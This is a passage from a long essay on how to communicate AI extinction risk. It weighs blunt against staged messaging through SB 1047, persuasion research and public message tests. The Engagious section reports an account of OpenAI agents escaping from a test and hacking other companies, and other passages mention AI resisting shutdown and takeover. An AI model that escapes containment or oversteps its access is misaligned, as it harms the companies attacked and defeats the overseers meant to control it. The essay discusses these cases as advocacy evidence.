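In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares agrees with Shah that different problems need different solutions. He says the measures that make sense against superintelligence are quite unlike those for deepfakes, or even for terrorists who use AI to make a bioweapon. He acknowledges that "There isn't zero overlap" and that pointing it out can win support. But he thinks the world is extremely unlikely to arrive at an adequate response by chance, without facing the actual problem.

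He also doubts that there is time to introduce people to the extinction claim gradually over many years. When he wrote in 2025, the heads of AI companies were saying that AI could outperform human AI researchers within one to four years. *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that this point may now be near. A student who hears about recommendation feeds in her first year, reaches the full claim in her third and then starts a doctorate may finish too late to help.

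Sophia had conceded much of this in 2022. Sophia thought goodwill and careful explanation were worthwhile if human-level AI was decades away, because a message with several steps of reasoning spreads slowly. If very little time was left, they would hardly matter, and nobody should advise students to start doctorates in machine learning either. Shah thought the answer depended less on the time left than on what the speaker wanted people to do.

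Shah's point matters because a legislature can act faster than a student can become a researcher. Suppose lawmakers would restrict the most dangerous AI training this year because they fear bioweapons. A campaigner with little time might do better to accept their votes than to spend the year explaining extinction risk. A shortage of time is a strong reason not to recruit researchers through a long series of gentle steps, but a much weaker reason not to make a mild case for a bill, provided the bill's measures also reduce the risk of extinction.

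### A bill about pathogens and power grids

California nearly enacted a bill of roughly this kind in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to prevent such harm, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession.

People worried about extinction played a large part in SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account, traces the bill partly to a meeting where the blogger's friend explained AI risk to a state senator. The post describes the bill as a way to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

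The public case for the bill was milder. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, defended it in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren. He wrote about new pathogens and about cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system. "Terminator" risks, he said, whatever the debate about them, "are not the focus of this legislation". Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, told 80,000 Hours that it was meant to pick up where President Biden's executive order on AI had left off, and he began with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Reporters described the bill in similar terms. In Fortune, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) presented it as a bill against uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

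Extinction was still part of the argument. Lofgren's original letter, on the House Science Committee Democrats' website (2024), had complained that the bill was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. The bill's supporters had to respond to criticism of the extinction claim without having made the case for it.

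The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the State Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recalls advising the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and about the need for enforceable rules. One drafter, a friend of his, took the veto as evidence that this advice was completely wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law.

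Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had said that regulation would put the United States behind China in AI, and J.D. Vance that it would entrench the big technology companies. People make these arguments about ordinary industries, so Soares concluded that politicians had not understood the bill as being about extinction. He also thought its modest contents looked suspicious, because people who believed that everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports. (That undersells a bill that also required testing and a means of shutdown.)

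Soares admitted that he and his friend had each taken the veto as support for what they already believed. His evidence is thin, since the remarks he quotes from Cruz and Vance are about regulation in general. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. Astral Codex Ten didn't believe him and blamed his wealthy allies in the technology industry. Whichever explanation is right, it is hard to see whom a warning about extinction would have won over. A commenter pointed out to Soares that the companies and investors who lobbied against the bill wouldn't have supported a stronger one. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had expected a more explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. He added that this could be hindsight.

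Later events slightly support the friend's position. Encode AI, where Calvin works, co-sponsored a successor bill, SB 53, which wrote the companies' voluntary commitments into law and protected whistleblowers. It has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The friend had meanwhile begun to doubt their sense of what people could say in public, but pointed out that bluntness might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025. A commenter who had worked on a report during 2023 agreed, and described strong private resistance to printing "extinction" and even "AGI".

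All of this is about whether the bill could pass. To learn whether people stop at the milder claim, someone would have to ask the 78 legislators who voted for the bill whether they ever went on to think about extinction.

### Bioterrorism in Washington

Soares's other case is the advocacy in Washington that relies on the danger of AI-assisted bioterrorism. He says he has watched friends and acquaintances in policy work promote this danger for years, and as far as he can tell, their efforts have led to nothing that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. A commenter on MIRI's communications plans similarly thought that many American policymakers had heard they should fear AI because of bioweapons but had never heard a clear argument about misalignment or takeover. If so, these policymakers stopped at the milder claim because nobody had clearly explained the stronger one to them.

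Some people who are given the milder claim may not need it. Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, which was that AI would improve itself and wipe humanity out. He thought this could start in as little as three years.

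At that dinner, the speakers stopped at the milder claim, though the official already had the stronger worry. Speakers who make their case in stages assume they know roughly what the listener already believes. If a guest had asked the official what worried him most, that guest could have skipped the first stage. But this is one official, in a story told by someone who collects such stories because they support his view. Preventing superintelligence is also a very high standard for judging the milder approach, and blunt advocates hadn't met it by 2025 either. The talk of bioterrorism did some good if it made bioterrorism less likely.

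### What a milder claim can build

A biomedicine graduate, commenting on Soares's post as an outsider, argued for raising milder concerns first. The graduate wrote that people will stare blankly if you begin with software that could take the planet apart, but that they can already see problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power. A few successes on those, the graduate argued, might give people the momentum to take on extinction risk.

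The fight over SB 1047 gives this some support. According to Astral Codex Ten, socialists used to suspect that people worried about extinction were promoting the technology companies by exaggerating what their products could do. Then those worried about extinction opposed several of the largest companies over the bill, and socialist magazines such as Jacobin covered the fight fairly. The blogger had expected the left never to accept an alliance with them, but thought the fight might have removed a real obstacle to working together. However, the left came to trust them because it saw them take a risk, and they might have earned the same trust while talking openly about extinction.

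The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. In its letter to the governor, the union seemed mainly concerned about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, while a later open letter put more emphasis on existential risk. People may have moved on from a milder claim, although some in show business had cared about the risk for years. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom the blog quotes, said that some of the actors who joined the campaign dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and supported the bill anyway. These actors had stopped at the milder claim, but their support for the bill counted as much as anyone's. People who join over a lesser concern can change a campaign's purpose, and Ball feared that AI safety would become a general anti-AI movement if it relied on such allies.

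A speaker also doesn't have to explain every step of the argument. In Sophia's example of the MIT student, a colleague explains the rest years later. In 2022 that second conversation might never have happened. Now that a prime minister discusses loss of control in front of a parliamentary committee, it is much more likely, so people who stop at the milder claim may be less likely to stay there.

People who accept the milder claim but never go on to worry about extinction can still do useful work. A government testing body can look for more than one danger once it has staff and access to the models, and the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute have already used their position to warn the prime minister about alignment. Shah did not object to people discussing the milder problems for their own sake.

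An organiser who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, told the graduate that recruiting people for reasons other than extinction had been harder than expected. The organiser had once believed that anyone who supported a pause for any reason would eventually come round to the risk of extinction, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI got its material shared in Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of about 80,000 people, it "literally got zero uptake", and media campaigns about copyright drew little attention. The organiser now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does. When it protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, for example, the signs, the speeches and a comic sketch all mentioned extinction.

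These copyright campaigns failed to attract artists, so we can't tell whether the artists would have gone on to engage with existential risk. One Facebook group is also a small test, and its members may have wanted help from people who cared about copyright itself. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that a familiar concern will attract many people.

### Small first steps

The vegan comparison relies on the idea that people who agree to something small become more willing to agree to something large. Psychologists have studied this as the foot-in-the-door technique, which Wildeford recommended. *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported the original two experiments. According to Macmillan Learning, the first involved 156 housewives from Palo Alto, California, chosen at random from the telephone directory. A caller asked some of them a few questions about the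 soaps they used. Days later, the caller asked to send five or six men to spend two hours listing everything in the women's cupboards. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

In the second experiment, with 105 women and 7 men, a different person made each request. The large request was to put a big, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" in the front yard. Of the people nobody had approached before, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. Even among people who had first signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, 47% agreed.

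That last figure makes the experiment a poor model of an argument. Signing a petition about litter teaches people nothing about road safety, so a chain of reasons wasn't what led them to accept the road-safety sign. A staged talk on AI, by contrast, is supposed to work because each claim supports the next.

Later research found a much smaller effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) combined the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.17 for the foot-in-the-door technique, even under the best conditions. That is roughly equivalent to 58.5% of people agreeing after a small first request and 41.5% agreeing without one. The door-in-the-face technique did almost as well, at 0.15. Both techniques needed a cause that benefits other people, as preventing extinction does. The delay between requests made no difference to the foot-in-the-door effect.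 The usual explanation for that effect was that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful. If so, a more demanding first favour should work better, but the combined studies showed no such pattern.

The technique can also backfire. In *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999), the second, larger request came either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or a different one. People agreed less often than a control group when the same person asked again immediately, and more often in every other condition. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) attributes such mixed results to several processes working at once. For example, people like to be consistent and to follow through on a commitment, but they also resist when they feel pushed.

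If this carried over to beliefs, it would count against moving from chatbots to extinction in a single evening, and would support Sophia's hope that somebody else will supply the next step later. But these experiments measured whether people complied with requests. People may agree to put up a sign out of politeness, but politeness wouldn't make them believe in human extinction. The research is more relevant to a campaigner who asks a lawmaker to vote for safety testing this year and for a limit on training the next, since those are two requests. Even there, an average effect of this size would leave most people's answers unchanged.

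### Whether one worry crowds out another

People might also stop at the milder claim because it uses up the attention they have for AI. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that tested the opposite direction, whether stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI does today, as critics of x-risk campaigns often say.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the New York Times. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated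 how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically unconvincing 0.12 in the third. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction, but the drop just missed significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third study, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than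 existential ones.

To judge a staged opening, we need to know whether reading about bias and lost jobs makes people less willing to consider extinction. The group that read only about immediate harms could help answer that, but Hoes and Gilardi report coefficients only for the extinction headlines. They also questioned people only once, in the same survey that showed them the headlines, whereas stopping at the milder claim happens over months. Their results do suggest that worrying more about one danger from AI doesn't require worrying less about another. People who stop at job losses probably do so because they have never heard a good argument for anything worse.

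Institutions differ from individuals because committees can hold only so many hearings and funders have only so much money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, argues that the experiments count against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. If a committee holds one AI hearing a year and spends it on bioweapons, it can't hold one on takeover that year, even if every member would have been willing to hear about both.

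Whether people stop at the milder claim may also depend on what the speaker says about the more extreme one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument weak overall, but accepts that talk of extinction could distract people somewhat if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist, and explicitly plays down current harms. Similarly, talk of milder dangers should be more likely to distract people from extinction if it plays extinction down. An adviser who tells lawmakers to forget the Terminator and worry about pathogens gives them a reason not to ask about AI takeover, which they wouldn't have if the adviser had only started with pathogens.

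## What message tests on the public have found

An adviser who tells lawmakers to forget the Terminator assumes that talk of extinction puts people off. Researchers and campaigners have tested that assumption on the general public, mostly in online surveys. Some asked people which message they preferred, some measured whether a message changed people's beliefs, and a few checked whether people did anything afterwards. Messages about extinction do badly when people choose between messages, but reading them changes people's beliefs.

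### Choosing between jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 to find which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They came from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI risk, and two partner organisations, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

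They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people pick the best and worst items from a short list. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. Suppose one question shows a woman messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and she picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Her two choices show which message she prefers in five of the six possible pairs. She prefers jobs to the other three, and she prefers both children and weapons to extinction. Her choices don't show whether she prefers children to weapons.

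With this many people, each message appears about 3,500 times. A simple score is the percentage of a message's appearances in which people called it best, minus the percentage in which they called it worst. A message called best 40% of the time and worst 15% of the time scores 25. Unlike rating messages out of ten, this method prevents people from giving every message the same high mark.

Messages about jobs did best on average. The three messages about children also did well, with similar scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

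The paper's summary describes existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. That age group includes most of the students whom AI safety groups try to recruit. The weapons theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which may be relevant when choosing between bioweapons and takeover for a briefing to conservative lawmakers.

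Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect a theme's score. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, in which a speaker says AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme scored about zero, because people called the other two messages best and worst about equally often. A different set of three extinction messages might also have scored differently. Trippenbach and colleagues also varied the tactics, using warnings, appeals to consensus and storytelling, and found that the theme mattered more than the tactic.

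A larger problem is that MaxDiff scores are relative. Respondents have to call some messages best and others worst, however persuasive they find the messages overall. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages gives the same answers as someone who would ignore them all, if both rank the messages in the same order. The ranking therefore shows that respondents tended to find other messages more compelling than an extinction message, but not how many people an extinction message would persuade.

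An average can also hide an enthusiastic minority. If 10% of people always pick an extinction message as the best, 60% always pick it as the worst, and the rest never pick it as either, it scores −50. A dull message that nobody picks as best or worst scores zero. The low score is a useful warning for a campaign that needs votes, but the extinction message might still be better for recruiting researchers.

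Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't check whether anybody acted. Their focus groups suggest that the winning theme, jobs, might not lead to much action, because participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. In the message test, people judged each message by itself and nobody contacted them later, so it can't show whether somebody who responds to a message about jobs ever goes on to accept the full claim.

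### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why talk of extinction fails. One is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death become anxious and defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to what they already believe. If so, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention but lead most of them to reject the message.

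The test gives some reason to doubt this. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people that they could die, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, people can face a message about mass death when they can picture it, so a reminder of death is not enough to make a message fail.

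Their next explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but most people guess far too low. They may therefore find it unrealistic that an AI could quickly go from helping with research to outperforming everyone. This could explain why people dismiss a long scenario about recursive self-improvement. It is a less convincing explanation for why they dismiss a short message, which can warn of extinction without mentioning growth.

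The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues think people are also more likely to engage with such information. Most adults can imagine losing a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The self-reference effect fits the ranking best, but not perfectly. Messages about mental health and inequality did poorly even though both are part of ordinary life, and people without children ranked the messages about children second.

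Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. They also mention the simpler possibility that most people think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. A gentler message might reach people who can't bear to think about death, but people who don't believe the claim need better reasons for it, which a message that leaves the claim out won't give them.

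In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, each of whom could give more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
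| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, which is surprisingly few if the main problem with the full claim is that it sounds weird. Some of those who wrote only that AI won't cause extinction may have been reacting to how absurd the claim sounded. Rethink Priorities also warns that people often don't know their real reasons and make up sensible ones afterwards. Still, most answers look like ordinary disagreements that a speaker could respond to. One person didn't understand why somebody couldn't just shut the computer off, which is a good question that the argument leaves unanswered.

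The most common objection, that other problems mattered more, was partly a reaction to the statement's wording. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." The organisers presumably chose those examples to show how serious the danger was, but these readers thought they exaggerated it. Some of them might have supported action on AI if nobody had asked them to rank it against other risks. Other people said climate change was more urgent, and younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that something else mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%).

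Many people also seemed to think nobody needed to worry about AI until it could cause extinction. One complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. That objection must be harder to sustain now than in 2023, though somebody who has only used a chatbot to write emails may still agree.

These people were in the minority. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Most people will accept a blunt sentence about extinction when they are shown one, but they don't think about it much. When Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Other worries may be a bigger obstacle than disagreement with the claim.

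### Getting people to sign something

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure action as well as opinion. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" in which most people are worried about AI and want more regulation, but few protest or join a campaign. The lab planned to tell separate groups about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance and extinction, then measure what people intended to do and whether they took a real action, such as signing a petition.

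The lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, gives the results on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction therefore came last in a second country and with a different method, which makes it much harder to attribute the result to Seismic's choice of messages or to MaxDiff. The trial also shows how much a ranking depends on which themes researchers include. Environmental damage did best by a wide margin, but it wasn't among the six themes in the Seismic paper, where jobs came first.

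The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the index to the most successful harm. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The scores also don't show how far apart the groups were in practice. If 30% of one group and 25% of another would join a campaign, an index can make that gap look large or small.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a promise to sign one. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, and comparing the openings would require separate rates for people who read about extinction and people who read about something milder. Signing an online petition is also one of the smallest things a person can do for a cause.

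According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that were happening now or that affected people they felt responsible for. This fits poorly with the idea that extinction messages do badly mainly because people avoid thinking about death. The messages could do badly because they don't make people angry. A data centre that raises your electricity bill has an owner to blame and a planning meeting to attend, but it is less obvious whom to be angry with about superintelligence or where to complain.

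The post's author sees the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than travelling to a protest, and because the townspeople were appealing to somebody with the power to stop a specific project. A blunt campaign with an equally clear demand might do better than a protest against AI development in general.

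### Changing what people believe

Blunt messages look better when researchers measure belief. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms. They asked Americans about AI before and after giving them seven or eight pages to read. The questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

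Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems. One version told readers that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and severe harms from AI. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

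The human-sounding wording made little or no difference. The Doomsday packet changed people's views substantially, and its readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues had included the packet only to check that a single reading session could change people's views.

This suggests that the content of a message affects listeners more than its wording. If a speaker changes only some of the words, listeners may still come away believing much the same thing. A speaker who wants a noticeably milder reaction will probably have to make a milder claim, which raises a problem of honesty. However, the experiment tested only one kind of wording, in neutral texts, so it can't show whether replacing "mesa-optimisation" with everyday words would help.

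People also seem to have read the frightening articles carefully. Hou and colleagues left out anybody who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. In the Doomsday group, 97 of 100 people passed, compared with 718 of 800 (about 90%) in the other groups. The questions were different, so the Doomsday articles may have been easier. But if talk of catastrophe made people stop paying attention, we would expect more of them to fail.

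However, Hou and colleagues paid everyone $16.50 to finish, and people rarely walk away from a task they are being paid for. A student passing a stall between lectures isn't paid to stay. The experiment shows that blunt material can persuade people who read it to the end, but not how many would have kept reading without payment.

Blunt messages may also lose some credibility. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment with three articles about existential risk. One appealed to fear, one to hope and one to both. The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. It did so even though readers found it less credible, which cancelled out part of its effect. That loss of credibility may matter more for a student organiser who starts with little of it than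 for a newspaper.

All three articles were about existential risk, so the experiment compared tones, not openings. A speaker can be both blunt and hopeful, for example by saying that AI could kill everyone and then describing what would prevent it. That might frighten people less.

Short explanations can apparently raise concern too, though the evidence is weaker. Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four texts on catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they were more supportive of regulation. Wilson asked people how much the text had changed their minds, so some may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Twenty of the 100 were his friends and relatives, who had even more reason to do so.

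Of Wilson's four texts, a story about gradually losing control of AI raised reported concern the most, and an explanation of why AI systems might seek resources and resist shutdown raised it the least. With about 25 people reading each text, differences this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time even if all four worked equally well. If the difference is real, it would be useful to know, because the explanation covers steps in the argument that many newcomers lack.

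A speaker might try telling people who don't yet see AI as a threat that the threat is close. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with job losses in March 2024. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that they surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, in 2030 or in 2060. A control group got no date.

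The nearer dates barely raised people's worry about losing their jobs. Only the group that read about 2060 became significantly more worried, perhaps because that date seemed more believable. None of the dates made much difference to how many people supported policies such as retraining workers or a universal basic income.

Jobs were the most popular theme in Seismic's test, but moving the predicted danger decades closer hardly changed what people wanted the government to do. This counts somewhat against the idea that a familiar danger will mobilise people if it feels close enough. It also fits the experiment on fear, since in both cases the more alarming version seems to have been harder to believe. But people had much less reason in early 2024 than they do today to think that AI could soon do their work, so a near date may sound more plausible now.

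Together with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines, these studies suggest that people can become more worried about AI after a few minutes of reading. They measured beliefs straight afterwards, so we don't know how much of the change remained a month later. It's also unclear from polls whether worry has grown over the years. The LessWrong post, citing Seismic, reports that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, citing Seismic's 2025 report among other polls, say such concern has held steady at around 60%.

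### A script that builds up to catastrophe

In July and August 2026, the market research firm Engagious tested something much closer to a staged opening, using dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a speech, so researchers can see how they react to each sentence. A group discussion usually follows.

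Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four parts:

1. Problems people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. A recent case in which an AI system misbehaved.
3. Future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
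4. Specific rules, such as government testing, incident reports and a way for companies to turn off their AI in a crisis.

To make catastrophe believable, the script in the July round quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This suggests that quoting well-known people doesn't make the risk credible to everyone, though Engagious tested only company heads. A conservative who distrusts Altman might still listen to a scientist, a general or a pastor.

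For the August round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked other companies. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Claims that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them. Engagious had expected to have to start with the familiar problems, but hadn't realised it would also need a real example before people took the later dangers seriously.

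The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the admission may have given them a familiar reference point. This fits Grace's model of weirdness as a signal. But Engagious introduced the incident and the admission together, so we can't tell how much the admission contributed.

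We also can't tell whether the gentle start was necessary, because every group in Engagious's research heard about jobs, children and data centres before catastrophe. If evidence is what persuades people, the incident might have made a blunt opening plausible too.

Dial tests generally use small groups, and the summary gives neither the group sizes nor the dial scores, so it is better as a source of ideas than as a measurement. Its most useful finding may be that in the July round people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were reluctant to support "more regulation" but accepted specific measures. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could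 enforce them.

People's objections were often about whether a policy would work. A speaker will still have to answer those objections, however softly they describe the danger.

### Putting the results into the recruitment formula

In the recruitment formula, *b* is the number of people who respond only to a mild opening, and *c* is the number who respond only to a blunt one. The message tests suggest that *b* is larger than *c* among the general public when responding means being willing to take political action. Extinction came last in both the American and British rankings, which is hard to explain if blunt messages attract as many extra people as mild ones.

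Even a perfect comparison of two separate messages would leave both numbers unknown, along with *a*, the number of people who would respond to whichever message they saw. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 14 people in a hundred respond to a mild message and 5 to a blunt one, including 4 who would respond to either. The totals would be the same if nobody would respond to both. If 80% of those who would respond to either message and 30% of those who would respond only to the mild one go on to accept the full claim, the staged opening brings in 6.2 recruits in the first case and 4.2 in the second. The blunt opening brings in 5 in both. A trial could therefore report identical results in the two cases, even though the staged opening is better in the first and the blunt opening is better in the second.

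There is still almost no data on the chance that a listener moves from the milder claim to the full one (sA or sB, depending on the listener). The closest evidence comes from the Engagious groups, and it suggests that the chance depends a lot on what the speaker says in between. Conservatives mostly didn't accept the script's argument for catastrophe when it relied on company heads, but did when it relied on a real incident. Even so, finding a danger plausible at the end of a session falls far short of accepting that AI could kill everyone, let alone deciding to work on it.

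The evidence is better about v, the value of somebody who stops at the milder claim, at least for voters. If people support safety testing and a means of shutdown whether or not they fear catastrophe, v is close to 1 for those policies. It is much lower for the script's proposal to give citizens more say over data centres, which does little to make AI controllable. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigns to start with jobs and children, concede that public pressure could stop at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. They think campaigners would have to deliberately link each familiar harm to broader rules.

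These tests offer little sign that a blunt campaign would create opponents. People can find a message the least compelling of four without turning against its cause. Where researchers measured belief, texts about catastrophe made people more concerned on average, even when they seemed less credible. For most of the public, the likelier danger is that people agree with a blunt message and then do nothing.

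None of these studies gave people the same material in two different orders, which would be the most direct test of blunt against staged openings. If 25% of people signed a petition after one order and 30% after the other, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 1,250 people in each group, or 2,500 in total. Social Change Lab recruited nearly 3,500. Researchers would have to let people close the page at any time, since some will leave before the later part, and ask them a few months later what they thought AI could do. The results would apply only to the public. AI researchers who know the technical literature, or lawmakers deciding how to vote, might react quite differently.

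## What happened when speakers were blunt

In message tests, researchers mostly pay strangers to read a few paragraphs. Campaigners have also presented the full claim to unpaid audiences, including book buyers, people at a lecture and several hundred lawmakers. They recorded some of the results but didn't give a similar audience a gentler version for comparison.

### Why MIRI gave up on diplomacy

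In 2024, MIRI explained why it had decided to state the full claim openly. Its communications manager wrote that several people had told the institute to be more diplomatic, to stay well within the Overton window, and to hoard "status and credibility points" without spending any on being weird. This is much the same as Wildeford's advice about weirdness points. MIRI rejected it for three reasons:

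1. Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach. Many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give a watered-down version in public, so somebody needs to give the candid one.
2. Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
3. The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full message could motivate them.

MIRI thought the last reason was probably the most important. It wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it expects ordinary political bargaining to turn most bills into ineffective compromises. It argues that lawmakers will pass strong enough laws, and enforce them, only if they understand that misaligned AI smarter than people would kill everyone, including their own children. In the recruitment formula, v is close to zero for a demand like this shutdown. But MIRI's reasoning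 doesn't support bluntness for a campaigner who wants safety testing or whistleblower protection.

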